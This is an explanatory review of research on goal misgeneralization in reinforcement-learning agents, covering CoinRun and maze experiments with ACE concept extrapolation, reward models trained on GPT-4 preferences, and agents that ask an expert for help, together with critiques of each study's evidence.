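Regret-based selection and goal-position randomization both need a correct reward in levels where the goal has moved. A designer may have such levels but no reward for them, for example if the agent first meets a moved goal after training. In ordinary levels, pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy earn the same reward, so the designer needs another source of information to tell them apart. Researchers have tried using a person's choice between two candidate rewards, a language model's preferences, and an expert who takes over some of the moves.

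### Choosing between two candidate rewards

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, let an agent see levels with randomly placed coins but gave it no reward there. Their method, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), looks for different reward functions that agree on the rewarded levels, so that someone can then choose between them. They describe these steps:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels and collects examples of situations that earned the reward and situations that did not. Each example contains the last two images, which show how the character is moving, and a grey bar whose shade encodes the action.
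2. The agent plays 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly to the right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps of each.
3. ACE compares the new images with the earlier examples and produces two candidate reward functions. One turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end, and the other getting the coin.
4. A person looks at two images, one that scores highly under each candidate, and picks the one that shows success.
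5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, with the chosen candidate supplying the reward.

The unrewarded levels show that the coin and the end of the level can be in different places, but not which of the two matters. The person's answer provides that one bit of information. The answer helps only if one of the candidates is the intended goal. If ACE had produced one candidate for the end wall and another for the ground in front of it, neither answer would have sent the agent to the coin.

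Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, one of his four co-authors, work at Aligned AI, which develops ACE. The team calls the algorithm proprietary and does not explain how it performs the third step. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later published a version for image and text classifiers in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, but the CoinRun agent may have used a different one. Aligned AI partly funded the 2025 work, and a patent is pending.

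The published version trains two classifiers together. Both have to give the right answers on the labelled data. On the unlabelled data, the algorithm finds the examples where the two already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently. If 1 means "reward" and 0 means "no reward", the part of the training loss for the unlabelled data is

(1/k) Σ [ ℓ(0 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | x, θ₂) ] + (1/k) Σ [ ℓ(1 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | x, θ₂) ],

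where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two classifiers and ℓ is the penalty for giving a label a low probability. The first sum covers the k examples most likely to get a 0 from the first classifier and a 1 from the second, and the second sum covers the k examples most likely to get the reverse.

Suppose the first classifier gives a picture of a coin on a ledge a 40% chance of being rewarded, and the second gives it 70%. The probability of "no reward" from the first and "reward" from the second is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If both give a picture of an empty corridor a 5% chance, the same calculation gives 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The algorithm would therefore pick the coin picture first and train the classifiers to disagree more about it. One classifier could then come to respond to the end of the level and the other to the coin.

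To choose k, the user has to estimate how often the two concepts disagree in the unlabelled data. When Daniels and colleagues assumed a disagreement rate of at least 50%, the method did poorly on data where the true rate was lower. In CoinRun the true rate could be very low. The 50 exploratory levels provide at most 2,500 moments, and the character can touch a coin in at most 50 of them, or 2%. The 2025 paper also warns that the classifiers may learn to disagree about some unrelated feature.

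Lee's *Diversify and Disambiguate* applies the same two steps to classifiers. The first step finds several functions that fit the labelled data but disagree on new data, and the second picks one using a little extra information, such as a few labels. Armstrong and colleagues knew of no earlier use of this approach in reinforcement learning.

### How much ACE improved the score

The team tested each agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. For comparison, they wrote a policy that receives no input from the game and picks at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving right while pressing down.

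| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over random rightward moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE without the human choice | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The standard agent had as much training as those of Langosco and colleagues, yet its success rate was only 3.63 percentage points above that of random rightward moves. With 50,000 test levels, that margin is too large to be explained by which levels were chosen. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent had simply learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, and so ran into more coins. They support this with a recording in which the agent jumps against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it.

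This explanation fits the agent's behaviour, but the comparison doesn't rule out a slight attraction to coins. Making the coin invisible to the standard agent, as Langosco and colleagues did with theirs, would have kept its skills the same and tested the explanation directly.

With ACE, the agent's success rate rose by about a fifth, from 59.13% to 71.70%. Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than four-fold improvement because they compare 16.20 with 3.63, not the success rates themselves. The agent still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels. The paper gives no score for an agent trained with real rewards in the same levels, so it is unclear how many of the missed coins a competent coin-seeking agent could have reached.

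In one recording, the ACE agent turns back for a coin while the standard agent stays at the wall. In another, the ACE agent jumps straight to a coin near some monsters while the standard agent stays on the left. These examples suggest that the ACE agent had learned to pursue the coin, at least in some levels. But it also had 100,000 extra steps of practice in levels like the test levels. Giving the standard agent the same practice, with a reward for reaching the right-hand end, would have separated the effect of practice from that of the new goal.

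Without the human choice, the agent was trained on the average of the two candidate rewards. If touching the coin ends the level, as it does in the ordinary game, this agent can get both rewards only by going to the end first and then coming back for the coin. That isn't possible in every level, which may be why it got fewer coins.

No independent replication seems to have been published, and the missing third step would make exact replication difficult. The main experiments in the 2025 paper use classifiers. The one most similar to training with a small fraction of randomized levels uses bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Ordinary training reached 51.1% accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst. By the same measure, ACE reached 70.9% with an assumed disagreement rate of 50%, but only 53.9% with an assumed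 rate of 10%.

### Preferences from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to supervise maze agents. They trained two agents for each goal region size, from 1×1 to 10×10. One received the game's reward for all 75 million training steps. The other received it for 50 million steps, and then the researchers paused its training.

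They showed GPT-4 a set of 300 paths that the paused agents had taken through training mazes and asked in what other settings the mouse might fail to reach the cheese. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4's answer included the fact that training could not distinguish the cheese from its location. The answer they print also lists other possible problems, including moving walls, larger mazes and fake cheese. The researchers followed up only the cheese's location, so their knowledge of the failure helped them select the right suggestion.

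Next they ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and recorded 158 paths, but did not train it on these runs. They formed 1,800 pairs of paths from mazes of equal size and asked GPT-4 which path in each pair it preferred. GPT-4 received the maze as a grid of numbers and the path as a list of coordinates. It chose the second path in 56% of pairs and the first in 43%, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

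They then trained a reward model, a network that assigns a number R to each step of a path, to reproduce these preferences. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of these numbers along two paths, the model's prediction is

P(path 1 preferred) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

When the model clearly favoured one path in a held-out test pair, GPT-4 had favoured the same path at least 95% of the time. But the model recognized only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences and treated most of the others as ties.

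Finally, the agent resumed training in its original mazes, with the cheese inside the goal region. Its new reward was

R′ = λ · R_model + (1 − λ) · R_game.

With λ = 1, the reward model replaced the game's reward completely for the remaining 25 million steps.

| Goal region | Test reward with λ = 1, compared with the game's reward throughout |
| --- | --- |
| 1×1 | No improvement |
| 2×2 to 7×7, and 9×9 | Higher, with the largest gain at 4×4 |
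| 8×8 and 10×10 | About the same |

All the agents kept the maximum reward in training mazes. Nait El Barj and Sautory give the test rewards only in a plot and report no repeated training runs. A gain at 9×9 but not at 8×8 or 10×10 suggests that chance affected at least some of the smaller differences. With λ = 0.5, the method made no difference in regions smaller than 4×4.

The agent did not improve at 1×1 because it resumed training in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner. In those mazes, even a perfect reward for approaching the cheese would also have rewarded approaching the corner. In large regions, the game's reward had already taught the agent to look for cheese, which left less to correct.

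The gains in between are harder to explain, because the game's reward distinguishes the cheese from the corner in those mazes too. The researchers believe that the reward model penalized the agent for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another possibility is that the model rewarded progress at each step, while the game rewards only the final one. A mouse that goes to the corner before the cheese loses very little of the game's reward, but it could lose much more if every step towards the cheese were rewarded. Training with a hand-written reward of this kind would have shown whether the language model's preferences were necessary.

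In this experiment, the missing information about the goal came from the prompt, which stated that the mouse should get to the cheese and which number marked the cheese in the grid. A short program could have used the same information to check whether each path reached the cheese, probably more accurately than GPT-4. Of 100 test paths, half of which reached the cheese, GPT-4 judged 77% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. It solved only 10% of 50 mazes itself, all of which needed three moves or fewer. The researchers take this as a sign that a language model can supervise a task it can't perform. That would be more useful where no simple program can check for success.

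Training used Procgen's easier difficulty setting and lasted less than half as long as in Langosco and colleagues' study, so the region sizes in the two studies are not directly comparable.

### Asking an expert for the next move

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) left the CoinRun agent's goal unchanged and let the agent ask an expert for help. They trained the agent on ordinary levels and the expert on levels with randomly placed coins. The agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the expert picked the next move whenever a chosen signal crossed a threshold.

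The expert supplies the missing information about the goal, which it learned from rewarded levels with moved coins. It stands in for a human supervisor, who would know the goal without such training. The first agent learns nothing from the expert's help, so it would still run past coins without the expert.

The team first tried five signals based on how sure the agent was of its move, such as the probability of its most likely action. They set the thresholds from ordinary levels. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asked whenever this probability was lower than in 80% of steps in ordinary levels.

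The agent scored higher with each of the five signals than without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the signals worked about equally well. Trinh and colleagues plot these scores against the share of steps with help but do not give the exact values.

Most of the requests for help came too late. The agent rarely asked the expert when it encountered a coin in the middle of a level, but asked repeatedly once it reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. In CoinRun the expert can sometimes still lead the character back, but such a late request would be useless if passing the coin were a harmful mistake.

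The thresholds are another sign that the agent was, overall, about as sure of its moves in levels with moved coins as in ordinary ones. The 20th-percentile threshold led to requests in very close to 20% of steps in the test levels too, and the same held for other percentiles. This makes sense for an agent that is trying to go right, since a coin on a ledge doesn't make that any harder.

The team next looked for unusual images with Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar images to points inside as small a sphere as possible. A new image counts as unusual if it lands far from the centre. The method barely improved on the first five signals when applied to the game picture, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better when applied to the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer, but the resulting requests were spread over the whole level, and the team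 found no connection between them and the coin's appearance.

Asking for help at random worked about as well as the better Deep SVDD method, and significantly better than the five signals based on the agent's moves. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many come early. If the coin is 40 steps into a level and the agent asks in 10% of steps, the expert chooses about four moves before the agent reaches the coin, while an agent that asks only at the wall gets no help on the way.

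### Whether the agent registers the coin

The team trained two more networks, with rewards in the test levels, to select at each step whether the agent or the expert should move. This tested how much better the timing could be. One network took the game image as input, and the other took only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. Both did far better than any other method, and better than the expert playing alone.

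| What the network saw | Share of steps with help when the coin was present | Share when it was absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The game picture | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The network that received the picture requested help only when a coin was present. The other network requested help near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. This was a good strategy for a network that couldn't detect the coin's location, because many coins lay on ledges.

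Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not capture the coin's existence, and that this limits methods that use that state to decide when to ask for help. The evidence supports this only for the second-to-last layer, which mostly needs to carry what the agent uses to choose its next move. Hilton and colleagues found a coin detector in the third convolutional layer of another CoinRun agent, though that agent also ran past moved coins. Training a simple model to predict the coin's presence from each layer would show where the information disappears. If an earlier layer still has it, a method that uses that layer might ask for help in time.

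### Later work on asking for help

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison by several members of the same team, tested 23 methods in 19 environments, including CoinRun. Asking for help at random again did surprisingly well, and no method came first in more than three environments. The researchers also trained networks directly on the test levels to decide whether the agent or the expert should move. In 15 of the 19 environments, these networks did better when their input included the raw image than when it contained only the agent's internal signals.

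These results support the earlier findings about when to ask for help, but they do not involve a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent in this study needed help because it had trained on easy levels and lacked the skill for the harder ones in the test.

The study also proposes a way to choose a threshold without access to the test levels or the expert. The trained agent acts as the expert in its own training levels and helps a weaker copy of itself. Danesh and colleagues report that methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. CoinRun was one of two environments where tuning under the real test conditions would have helped noticeably more. Tuning on the training levels would probably be even less useful for moved coins. The agent and its weaker copy would both run right in levels where that is always correct, so the tuning would not reward asking for help about a coin.

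Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, present an algorithm that lets an agent ask a mentor for help and apply the answers to similar situations. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent's total shortfall in reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The agent therefore asks less often over time and eventually needs almost no help.

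The guarantee depends on a suitable measure of similarity. For the CoinRun agent, the measure would have to distinguish a ledge with a coin from an empty ledge. A measure based on the agent's second-to-last layer might not, and the agent would then apply what it had learned about empty ledges and run past the coin without asking.

A warning could also come from the agent's training history instead of its internal state. In 2026, Brown and Young framed the problem as predicting, from how an agent was trained, which goals it will pursue in environments it has never encountered. With a reliable prediction, a supervisor could know to watch for moved coins before the agent first ran past one. So far they have tested such predictions on choices between coloured shapes, but not as a signal for when to ask for help.
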